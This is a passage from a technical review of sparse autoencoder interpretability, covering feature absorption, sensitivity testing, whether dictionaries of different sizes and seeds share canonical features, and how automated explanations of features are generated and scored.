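Researchers can deal with this by writing new text to test the feature. Templeton and colleagues did so with a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name in Python. That example fit at least three descriptions: typos in general, typos in code, and errors in code. The feature also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme but not on misspellings in English prose, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It then fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so it wasn't limited to typos. They concluded that it represents many kinds of errors in code.

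### How a narrow feature takes over from a broad one

A feature's top examples can't show where it should fire but doesn't. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, identified feature absorption as a common cause of these failures.

They studied spelling, where the right answer is clear. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, prompts with worked examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the model's vector at that word and trained a linear probe to recognise each first letter from the vectors. For each letter, they looked for the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

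In one dictionary of about 16,000 features, the feature for words beginning with S detected them fairly well. Its F1 score, which combines the share of S words it catches with how often it is right when it fires, was 0.81 out of 1. But it didn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. A narrower feature that responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT" fired instead.

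Chanin and colleagues checked whether this narrower feature also carried the information about the letter. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction. Ablating it damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other feature. When they removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe and repeated the test, the effect almost disappeared, so the feature's contribution to spelling came from that part.

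This is strong evidence for the word "short", and it shows why top examples are not enough to tell what a feature responds to. Someone reading the S feature's top examples would see a list of S words and have no reason to notice that "short" was missing. From the other feature's examples, they would call it the "short" feature and not learn that it also supplies the first letter.

The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE learns this arrangement. Let $g_1$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $g_2$ its direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular. Chanin and colleagues consider a parent feature and a child feature with the following weights, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

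| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | $g_1-\delta g_2$ | $g_1$ |
| Child | $g_2$ | $g_2+\delta g_1$ |

On an S word other than "short", the model's vector is $g_1$, so the parent fires at strength 1 and the child is silent. On "short" the vector is $g_1+g_2$, so the parent fires at $1-\delta$ and the child at 1. The reconstruction is then

$$(1-\delta)\,g_1+(g_2+\delta g_1)=g_1+g_2$$

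which is exact for every value of $\delta$. The reconstruction error gives training no reason to prefer one value over another, but the sparsity penalty does. If $p_{11}$ is the probability of "short" and $p_{10}$ the probability of any other S word, the average total activation is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}$$

This is lowest at $\delta=1$, when the parent does not activate on "short". The calculation lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than one, so it understates the total activation under absorption in many SAEs. If decoder directions must have length one, full absorption is still the best solution, but it reduces the total activation on "short" from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1.

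Small experiments with known features show the same effect. An SAE recovered four independent features perfectly. When Chanin and colleagues changed the data so that one feature (the child) appeared only alongside another (the parent), the SAE's parent feature stopped firing on the child's cases. If the parent's strength varied a little, the absorption was only partial, and the SAE's parent feature fired at about 0.22 on a typical case instead of 1. Absorption was also partial when 5% of the child's cases occurred without the parent.

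### How common absorption is

To count cases of absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues first had to separate it from ordinary splitting. In one dictionary, the letter L has one feature for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l, so a word that activates either one does not count as a gap. They added features to each letter's set as long as each addition raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

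They then took words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the features in the set. For each word, they estimated how much each remaining feature contributed to the correct answer. They counted the word as absorbed if the most important feature had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and if ablating it lowered the score for the correct letter by at least 1.0 more than ablating the second most important feature. A random direction in this model would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the probe, so the cosine condition is weak and the ablation condition mostly determines which words count as absorbed.

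They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and a smaller number that they trained on two other models. Rates were higher in larger SAEs and in sparser ones. The true rates are probably higher than the measured ones, because the method misses cases in which the parent still fires weakly or several narrow features together fire in its place. The method also can't measure absorption after layer 17 of Gemma, where the model has already moved the information about the first letter to a later token.

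Spelling may be a bad case, though. Every word has a first letter, and large dictionaries contain many features for individual words, so unusually many features could absorb a letter feature. Absorption rates for a broad subject such as mathematics could be quite different. Even for spelling, absorption isn't inevitable. In Peng and colleagues' smallest dictionary, for example, the broad "a" feature fired on most of the words with each longer prefix they tested.

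### Absorption also hides children from cosine searches

Activation cosine can't find an absorbed child in the same dictionary as its parent. The two features never fire on the same token, so their cosine is zero. Masking and a coverage test fail for the same reason, even though every word that activates the child begins with S.

The effect on decoder cosine is the opposite. In Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment, the parent concept is present in 25% of cases and the child in 5%. If absorption is complete, the three measures change as follows:

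| Similarity of parent and child | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Activation cosine | 0.45 | 0 |
| Masked cosine | 1 | 0 |
| Decoder cosine | 0 | 0.71 |

So a researcher can find the child with decoder cosine only after absorption, when the child's direction includes the parent's, and with the activation measures only before absorption. In this example, a researcher who used both would find the child in either case.

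The features for S and "short" have cosines of about 0.6 and 0.12 with the probe, so the shared letter contributes only about 0.07 to their similarity. If the rest of their directions are perpendicular, their decoder cosine is also about 0.07, which is below any ordinary cut-off. The toy experiment gives 0.71 because the letter makes up half of the child's squared length. The real "short" direction mostly represents other things, and the letter is a small addition that matters because the feature fires so strongly.

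A parent from a smaller dictionary may still overlap with the child. If that dictionary has no separate "short" feature to absorb the word, its S feature should fire on it. The masked cosine between this broad feature and the larger dictionary's "short" feature could then be high. This is a good reason to look for refinements across dictionary sizes, as Bricken and colleagues did, and not only within one dictionary. However, the smaller dictionary has to be small enough to lack a separate "short" feature. The dictionary whose S feature failed to fire on "short" was already the smaller of the two public sizes that Chanin and colleagues examined.

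Searches within one dictionary will therefore miss some real families. A completely absorbed child would fail both O'Neill and colleagues' test of how often two features fire together and Peng and colleagues' requirement that the parent fire on most of the child's texts.

A person can find what these searches miss by checking text where a feature unexpectedly does not fire. Someone who tries the word "short" sees that the S feature does not fire and that another feature does. Readers of Arabic text found the feature for the prefix "al-" in the same way. But the person has to try the right word, and needs an ablation to learn what the second feature contributes.

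### Testing for gaps with new text

Chanin and colleagues could detect gaps because they knew which words begin with S. Most features have no such list, but the sensitivity score from *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* doesn't require one. For each feature, the researchers collected the ten strongest examples and five more sampled with a preference for strong activations. They asked a language model to write ten new passages with the same properties, then measured the share that activated the feature. They didn't give the model a written description of the feature because doing so in early trials made the new passages less likely to activate it. The descriptions were apparently often too general.

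The researchers applied the test to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with high scores for interpretability, 82 (6%) fired on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 (2%) fired on a fifth or fewer. But the researchers excluded nearly 80% of the features they sampled, because those features fired too rarely or stopped firing when the examples were cut to about 20 tokens. Many narrow refinements are rare or depend on a long context, so they may fail the test more often than these figures suggest.

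A blinded check with human raters showed that bad writing was not the main cause of the failures. The raters judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples.

However, this doesn't establish that the features have arbitrary gaps. The raters saw the same kind of examples as the language model, so they could all have missed the same condition. For example, one feature responds to base64 that encodes text. A rater would probably have called a new string of random base64 indistinguishable from that feature's examples, but the feature should not fire on it. Low sensitivity can mean that a feature misses some of the inputs it should fire on, or that it responds to a narrower category than people think.

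The same ambiguity affects the comparison between dictionary sizes. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Either more absorption or finer splitting into features whose differences are hard to see would cause such a fall. In both cases, the top examples are a less reliable guide in the large dictionaries where most refined features are. The decoder cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour doesn't identify the features with low sensitivity, since its correlation with sensitivity was only 0.06.

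### Finding what one looks for

People also see patterns that aren't there. The BERT study included 29 sets of ten randomly chosen sentences, and the annotators didn't know which sets these were. At least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets, and both did in four of them. The annotators also differed a lot in how many patterns they found, from 0.56 per set for one to 1.6 for another.

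Agreement between two readers is therefore a useful but incomplete safeguard. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that certain topics are common in their collections, so ten random sentences may have something in common that has nothing to do with the neuron.

Expectations also affect which features people find. The critic of Templeton and colleagues searched the 34-million-feature dictionary for counterparts to 22 safety-related features that they had listed for the 1-million-feature one. By the critic's count, only seven had a counterpart. For example, a feature for villainous plots to take over the world matched one for the desire to seize power, but features for phishing, betrayal and spying had no match. The critic took this as evidence that SAEs don't consistently find the same features.

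One commenter replied that the published list was never meant to be exhaustive, and estimated an 80% chance of finding counterparts for at least some of the other features, given access to Anthropic's map of the dictionary. The critic found this plausible but wondered how the researchers had found the features they listed, since some formed such neat pairs.

Templeton and colleagues say they mainly found features by writing prompts about a concept and seeing which features fired. Their list therefore depends on which prompts they tried with which dictionary, and a feature may be missing only because nobody looked for it. The main text of their paper describes two features in the larger dictionary that could fill gaps in the tally. One is for scam emails, which is close to phishing, and the other is for treacherous turns, which is close to betrayal. These pairs are about as similar as some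 that the critic accepted.

So the tally is weak evidence about the SAEs and better evidence about the limits of manual searches. A list of features that people happened to find can't show which features are absent. A cosine search would be much more informative here. Comparing the 22 features with the whole larger dictionary would take about 740 million cosines, which a graphics processor could compute in seconds. Someone would then have to read the nearest neighbours to check them.

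### What sampling the whole range can repair

Sampling from every level of activation corrects the impression that the strongest examples are typical. Bricken and colleagues did this with 11 intervals in their blinded rating, and Templeton and colleagues also published random examples from evenly spaced intervals. But evenly spaced intervals don't show how common each level is. If most activations are weak, the lowest interval may contain nearly all of them and still supply the same number of examples as the highest. The critic suggested sampling from each tenth of the activations, ranked by strength, or at least printing the share that falls in each interval. Tenths would represent typical activations better, but even spacing ensures that the rare strong ones appear, so it is probably better to keep the even spacing and print the shares.

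Both kinds of sampling draw on the same collection of text, and a reader can still see a pattern in ten unrelated passages. Mixing in sets of random passages without telling the reader would at least show how often that happens.

Gaps are the hardest problem because the feature's activation there is zero. Adding random passages where the feature doesn't fire would rarely help. If a missed case occurs once in 10,000 tokens, examining one token in each of a hundred such passages has only about a 1% chance of finding one. It would be more efficient to sample tokens where a broad feature from a smaller dictionary fires but its closest match in the larger dictionary doesn't. If the smaller dictionary's S feature fires on "short" and its match doesn't, the word would appear on the list without anyone having to think of it.

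## Is there a fixed set of refined features to find?

Using a small dictionary to look for gaps in a larger one makes sense only if the two describe some of the same features. A search can miss a refined feature only if that feature exists. Within one trained dictionary, this is easy to check because the list of features is fixed and a program can find which ones fire only where the parent fires. But researchers usually want to learn about the language model, for example how many kinds of " P" it distinguishes. If a search of one dictionary finds twelve and another dictionary for the same model contains twenty, the search did not necessarily miss eight.

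Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that an ideal set of features exists and that larger dictionaries come closer to it. Later work has produced evidence both for and against this.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs don't find a canonical set of units. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units can't be broken into smaller ones.

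Their test of completeness extends the 2024 comparison of two GPT-2 dictionaries to a series of five, ranging from 768 to 12,288 features. At each step, they add the features from the larger dictionary with no close match in the smaller one. They then replace the smaller dictionary's features, in groups, with the remaining new features that have similar decoder directions. On average, adding the unmatched features lowered the reconstruction error, which suggests that those features contained new information.

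Small dictionaries therefore lack some features altogether, and a narrow feature with no parent in a smaller dictionary may be new. The same would be true if dictionaries were steadily approaching a complete set, so this doesn't show that every dictionary must be incomplete.

The groups also contained features from the larger dictionary that were close to several features in the smaller one, which ordinary splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can cover these with six features, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so only one has to fire. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although they represent nothing new. On this account, a refined feature for blue squares results from how the SAE was trained and needn't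 be a unit of the model.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether a real model's features are combinations of simpler ones by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had to rebuild each direction from a dictionary of only 2,304 directions, using about four at a time. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

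A language model then read the descriptions of a feature's parts and tried to pick the feature's description out of five. Over 1,000 features, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers described random features, so knowing the rough topic would often be enough. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein feature could be partly a combination of these parts and partly something specific to Einstein.

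Better evidence, which doesn't depend on descriptions, comes from an experiment by Leask and colleagues. They replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest ones from an ordinary GPT-2 SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder. The meta-SAE did only slightly worse, so its directions are much like the features that a small SAE learns directly from the model. A refined feature can have several parents, as the Einstein feature does, but a nearest-neighbour search returns only one.

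If training causes these combinations, a different training objective should produce fewer of them. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) trained an SAE for GPT-2 large with a penalty on decoder directions that a meta-SAE could easily rebuild. An ordinary SAE of the same size had one feature for "too", while the new one had a feature for "too hot" and another for "me too". The new SAE also had three features for "let" instead of one, covering suggestions ("let's go"), changes of topic ("let me now turn to") and permission.

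The average effect was small. Interpretability scores rose from 0.230 to 0.248, and only 51.6% of matched features improved. Levinson also reports that features fired together 7.5% less than in the ordinary SAE, but four other ordinary SAEs had less co-firing than the one used for comparison. Against their average, the reduction would be about 2%, if the measurements are comparable. The "too" and "let" examples still suggest that an SAE can gain refined features without getting larger.

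### Dictionaries with different starting weights

An SAE's training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched the features one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

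By this rule, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features each for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each for the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When nine Pythia dictionaries were compared, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight.

The unshared features were harder to explain on average, but many made sense. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted fairly well where it would fire. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary fires on characters inside longer words, and the two have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Someone looking for refinements of a legal-citation feature could therefore find the country-name feature in the first dictionary but might not find it in the second, even with a correct search.

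Leask and colleagues found much better agreement when they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, with 94% of features having a match above 0.7. They compared only decoder directions, but the more important difference is probably the type of SAE. Theirs penalized total activation, while Paulo and Belrose mostly used SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap when they tried SAEs with a penalty.

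*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features and 64 active at a time. On average, a feature had a decoder match of at least 0.7 in 75% of the other runs, but this varied widely. 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Further training reduced that last group to about 8%, where it levelled off. SAEs with a penalty had almost no features that rarely reappeared, but they reconstructed the model's vectors less accurately.

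The features that rarely reappear fire less often and mostly respond to surface details of the text. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for the stable features. This suggests that families like " P", which divide up the uses of a word fragment, could be among the hardest to reproduce, although nobody has tested that family.

Suvorikova and colleagues found a similar pattern using activations instead of directions. They measured the total mismatch between SAEs trained with different seeds in three language models. The weakest features accounted for about 10% of the total squared activation but 28–40% of the mismatch.

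Together, the directions of these unstable features cover nearly the same region of the model's vector space in every run. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lie in a single plane, to show how this can happen. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs, because there are many ways to divide up a plane. In a region like this, what the model represents can be definite even if no single set of refined features is the correct way to divide it.

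### Whether more data helps

Perhaps the runs produce different features because they use too little training text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* tests this by comparing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. By Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of its features with the reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 29%. For SAEs with a penalty on total activation, the share rose from 28% to 47%.

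The results look very different without the 0.7 cut-off, with the encoder and decoder matchings choosing the same partner for 67% of features at 5 million tokens and 83% at 50 million. The SAEs apparently learned rough counterparts early, but the features' directions took far more data to stabilize. The SAEs already reconstructed the model's vectors nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features have stabilized.

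Training two SAEs on more data doesn't guarantee that they will learn the same features. The paper proves that they will converge on the same features if, among other conditions, all the best solutions have the same features and training reaches one of them. If several sets of features are equally good, more text won't favor one over the others.

These percentages may also be too favourable. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries, such as number 2,782 in each. This would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, SAEs with different seeds would probably agree less.

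*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that if separate runs don't agree, they can't reliably be recovering the true features. This is right about the features on which the runs disagree. But the disagreement shows a limit of SAEs, and a true set of features could still exist.

### The case for a fixed set

Peng and colleagues assume that a fixed set exists and work out what SAEs should then learn. They suppose that a model builds each of its vectors from a few entries in one long list of atomic features. Under their recovery principle, an SAE too small for the whole list should still learn the most common entries, provided it allows the right number of active features. A larger SAE should keep these and add rarer ones.

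They explain the idea with a person who has a very small vocabulary and sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for the pair would save a word, but describing a tree on its own would then take that word plus another for "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more useful, and they remain useful as the vocabulary grows.

The proof covers a feature only if it is more common, by some constant factor, than all the features left out of the dictionary combined. If the frequency of the $n$th most common feature is proportional to $1/n^2$, the number of features the proof covers grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. Support for the principle therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

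Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They counted a feature as persistent if it had a one-to-one match with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. For the Gemini model, they also retrained some SAEs with a different seed.

| Dictionary size | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched in another run of the same size, Gemini |
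|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

They emphasise the figure of about 70% for the 4,096-feature dictionaries, which is the most favourable result among the three sizes here. But the result at 32,768 looks better given the last column, which shows that changing only the seed already leaves 46% of those features without a match. Moving to larger dictionaries leaves only a few more unmatched. As the principle predicts, common features were more likely to persist.

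SAEs trained on different collections of text also shared 26–59% of their features. The share was at most 15% for principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most.

### Parents that disappear and return

According to Peng and colleagues, broad features split only temporarily as dictionaries grow, so larger dictionaries can still keep the common features. Their example is a family of three atomic features, for pets, dogs and cats. An SAE with room for only one feature learns a blend that fires on all pets. With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and neither fires on all pets. With room for three, it can learn all three atomic features separately, including one that fires on all pets.

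The letter "a" follows this pattern in the Gemini dictionaries. The smallest dictionary's feature for words beginning with "a" fires on most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". In the 2,048-feature dictionary, the best feature for "a" fires on only 24% of "ab" words, 34% of "ap" words and 39% of "as" words. In the largest dictionary, these figures are 95%, 93% and 98%. Several other letters show a similar fall and recovery.

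However, the effect may come from the limit on active features rather than from dictionary size. The smaller dictionaries allowed 32 active features per text and the largest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in the smaller ones too, the effect disappeared. The explanation still makes sense, because a tight limit encourages blends such as "pet and dog", which needs one active feature instead of two. But training a larger SAE with the same tight limit might not bring the parent features back.

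At 4,096 features, allowing more of them to be active lowered persistence from 73% to 59% for Gemini and from 69% to 64% for Nemotron. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement between seeds when more features were active, as did *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. So the setting that preserves broad features seems to make others less reproducible. 128 active features may be too many for a small dictionary. Peng and colleagues say the limit has to suit the data, but they don't have a way to identify the right one in advance.

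All of this evidence comes from embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text. A language model produces a vector for every token, and many of the refined features in the 2023 paper depend on the words just before a token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing language-model activations as a natural next step.

### Letters, continents and kingdoms

In their tests with labelled data, they calculated, for each label, the F1 score of the best single feature on held-out data. These tests don't use cosine similarity.

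The first dataset contained 200,000 common English words with labels for 26 first letters and 216 two-letter prefixes. The second contained about 69,000 cities with labels for six continents and 87 countries. The third contained scientific and common names for about 123,000 species, with labels from kingdom down to genus.

At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 features. Large dictionaries also had separate features for a parent category and its child in more cases. If dictionaries only became finer as they grew, they should have become worse at identifying continents and kingdoms. These results are the best evidence that broad features and their refinements can coexist in a large dictionary.

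It doesn't show that those features are indivisible, or that the other hundred thousand or so belong to a fixed set. The researchers chose categories that people already recognise, and the results for cities depended on how they presented the names. They embedded questions such as "what continent is Paris in", because no dictionary of any size reliably identified the continent from a city's name alone. Anyone who entered only city names would have concluded that the continent features were missing.

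### Which features are the combinations?

Peng and colleagues find blended features too, but in small dictionaries. One feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary fires on the word "transform" and also on a question about Autobots, the robots in the Transformers films. They write its direction as a mixture of five feature directions from the largest dictionary, which represent the word itself, change in general, the film franchise, electrical transformers and mathematical transformations. Leask and colleagues did the reverse, building a large dictionary's features from those of a small one.

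Decomposing a feature into others doesn't show that the others are more basic, because we can often do the reverse as well. "Blue square" is the sum of "blue" and "square". But the average of "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" is mostly "blue", so the broad feature is also a combination of the narrow ones.

Peng and colleagues try to break this tie by counting active features. They assume that the atomic features occur in every possible combination and that their strengths vary freely. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can reproduce the vectors exactly with fewer active features per text, and that any smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least twice as many.

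The coloured shapes don't meet these conditions. No shape is both blue and red, and if "blue" and "square" always have the same strength, a single direction represents the pair exactly, so the nine-feature dictionary is sparser. A second proof covers families in which only one child is active at a time, but the strengths still have to vary. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how freely concepts combine inside real models, which neither group measured.

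### How much depends on the cosine

Most of the evidence for both views relies on a decoder cosine threshold of about 0.7, sometimes with an encoder cosine as well. This is a serious problem because the dispute is about whether cosine similarity can recognise refined features. The value 0.7 also has no special status. Leask and colleagues lowered it to 0.4 for Gemma because features there stopped reducing the error at a lower cosine.

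The cut-off can make two runs look more different than they are. Suppose both runs learn the same parent, with direction $p$, and a child that fires on exactly the same texts. In one run the child's direction is $d$, perpendicular to $p$. In the other it is $d-\lambda p$, rescaled to length one, and the parent's activations make up the difference. The cosine between the two versions of the child is

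$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}$$

which drops below 0.7 once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.02. The rule would then count the same refined feature as two different ones. A comparison of activations would still match them, with a cosine of 1.

Cosine similarity can also hide real changes. The "a" feature in the 2,048-feature dictionary misses most words in "ab", but its decoder direction has a cosine of about 0.92 with that of the "a" feature in the largest dictionary, so by this measure the two easily count as the same feature. The most distinctive prediction of Peng and colleagues is that the parent feature disappears and then returns. This pattern shows up only because they tested which words the feature fires on.

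Several of their other results hold under a different measure. When they matched features by the Pearson correlation of their activations, again with a cut-off of 0.7, 60% of the 4,096 Gemini features and 66% of the Nemotron ones were persistent. SAEs trained on different text shared 22–61% of their features by this measure. They could also use activations to compare the two embedding models, whose directions are unrelated. In the largest dictionaries, about 11,000 features (8%) matched, and lowering the cut-off to 0.5 raised this to about 27,000 (21%).

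Reconstruction error, however, supports the claim that small dictionaries are incomplete. Leask and colleagues also measured how well decoder and activation cosines agree in their two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries ($R^2=0.87$ when the decoder cosine is above 0.5), so their matches would probably change little if they used activation cosines instead. Paulo and Belrose's figures are more sensitive to the choice of method, since they depend on two cosines and a one-to-one matching. The differences they found between seeds are probably real, because many of the unmatched features look unrelated, but 30% and 42% are not reliable estimates of how many concepts two runs share.

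### What this means for a search

If Leask and colleagues are right, there is no single correct number of refinements of " P" in the model. A researcher can ask which ones a particular dictionary contains, and should report the dictionary's size, its seed and how many features it allows to be active. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A feature that appears in only one dictionary may still be useful, for example to detect legal citations.

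If Peng and colleagues are right, it is better to look for both parents and children in the largest available dictionary that allows enough active features, and decoder cosine should become less useful as dictionaries improve. They think the features clustered around Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature have similar directions because they still share an ingredient, such as San Francisco, that should have its own feature. Once it does, the parent and its children may be nearly perpendicular, and a search would have to use activations or examples to connect them. In the 2023 conjecture, by contrast, the ideal set of features itself contained tight clusters.

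On either view, it is worth training a second SAE with another seed to check whether a refined feature reappears, preferably by comparing the text on which it fires. Reading examples can't replace this check. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Many of the resulting features had convincing automatic explanations, but few of them reappeared with another seed.

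## Automated reading and searches that combine both methods

People interpret features well but can't read enough of them to cover a whole dictionary, which similarity measures can do without showing what the features mean. A language model that reads examples might be able to interpret features across the whole dictionary, if its explanations are precise enough to distinguish a refined feature from closely related ones.

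### How a language model explains a feature

Researchers at OpenAI introduced the basic method for single neurons in 2023. One language model reads passages that activate the neuron and writes an explanation. A model then gets only that explanation and some new passages, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

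Bricken and colleagues adapted this to SAE features the same year. For each feature, they gave Claude 2 ten examples of the strongest activations, two from each of 12 other activation levels, five random passages, and ten passages in which the feature's top tokens appear in other contexts. Claude 2 then predicted activations for 60 new nine-token passages, 20 of which also had the top tokens in other contexts. Those 20 matter most for refined features. For a feature that fires on "the" in machine-learning papers, they include "the" in ordinary prose, where an explanation that mentions only "the" would wrongly predict that the feature fires.

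Predicting a feature's activation on every token takes a lot of compute, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used yes-or-no questions instead. Their pipeline records activations on 10 million tokens, then shows 40 passages of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B, with the activating tokens marked, and has it write an explanation of the feature. A second model tests the explanation in two ways. In detection, the model decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, the model sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the feature.

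They estimate that explaining a million features this way costs $200. At that rate, explaining Anthropic's 34-million-feature dictionary would cost about $6,800, while a person would need well over a thousand working years to do it. Scoring the explanations costs more. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $5 to explain 540 features with GPT-4.1 and $45 to score the explanations. Scoring all 34 million features at that rate would cost about $2.8 million, so it makes sense to score only a shortlist.

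### Which examples to show

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the examples. Showing the explainer only the strongest activations produced concise, specific explanations that often didn't fit the weaker ones. Sampling randomly from all the activations produced explanations that covered more of them but sometimes fit the strongest ones less well. Taking equal numbers from each tenth of the activations could produce explanations too broad to be informative.

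Later studies choose examples in different ways. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) uses four examples from each tenth of the activations, while the study of language-specific features uses the 40 strongest examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quarter of the activations.

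A mixture like this is probably best for refined features, since an explanation that is too broad will also fit sibling features and one that is too narrow will leave out part of what the feature does. Passages that contain the same token but don't activate the feature, as in the 2023 design, would probably help more than changing the mix of activating examples, which doesn't show the explainer what the feature doesn't respond to.

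Narrow features may also have too few examples. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 30% fired no more than 200 times in their 10 million tokens, and 15% never fired. In a dictionary of 16,000 for the same model, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times. This was partly due to the choice of text. On a collection closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% of the larger dictionary's features never fired. The passages may also be too short to show what a feature depends on. A feature for "the" in papers on gravitation might depend on a word 50 tokens earlier, outside the passage given to the explainer.

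### What the scores reward

Suppose a refined feature fires on " P" in only one kind of context, about once in 100,000 tokens, while " P" appears once in 1,000. The explainer writes "fires on the token P". A typical detection test has 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. The judge gets the first 50 right because they all contain " P". A random passage of 32 tokens has only about a 3% chance of containing " P", so the judge also gets about 48 of the others right, and the explanation scores 98%. On ordinary text, 99% of the explanation's predictions that the feature fires would be wrong.

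Comparing detection with fuzzing wouldn't reveal the problem. Paulo and colleagues point out that an explanation with the right tokens but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the tokens are common. The lower detection score would expose a label of "the", because many random passages contain the word, but the drop would be very small for a label of " P".

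A score depends heavily on which passages the judge sees. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, uses only 14 passages per feature.

| Study | Passages chosen because the feature fires | Other passages | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 30, from all levels | 10 random | 20 with the top tokens in other contexts |
| *SAEBench* | 2 strongest, 2 weighted towards strong activations | 10 random | None |
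| *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* | 50, from all levels | 50 inactive | None |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Up to 50, from all levels | 50 random inactive | Up to 50 where a feature with a similar decoder direction fires |

On the *SAEBench* passages, a judge who always answered that a rare feature doesn't fire would usually get 10 of 14 right, or 71%. A score in the seventies may therefore mean very little for such a feature.

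The near misses in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* come closest to a direct test of whether an explanation separates siblings. They should work well for the base64 features, whose decoder directions are similar, but less well for families like the letter prefixes, whose directions can be almost perpendicular. For " P", choosing passages that contain the token would be safer, and the explanation "fires on the token P" would then score about 50%. In the same study, two language models write explanations and test each other's, which makes a judge less likely to accept a vague explanation just because it would have written the same one.

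Bricken and colleagues also tried weighting passages by how common each kind is in real text. Most of their features fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so nearly all the weight fell on random passages, where a feature's activation is almost always zero. This weighting favours explanations that are too narrow, because even a few false predictions lower an explanation's score much more than missing most of the feature's activations does.

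It still might not penalise "fires on the token P", because the near misses received the same tiny weight as the feature's strongest activations. In the example above, " P" in other contexts is 99 times as common as the feature itself. Reporting missed and false cases separately, and measuring the false cases on near misses, would be better.

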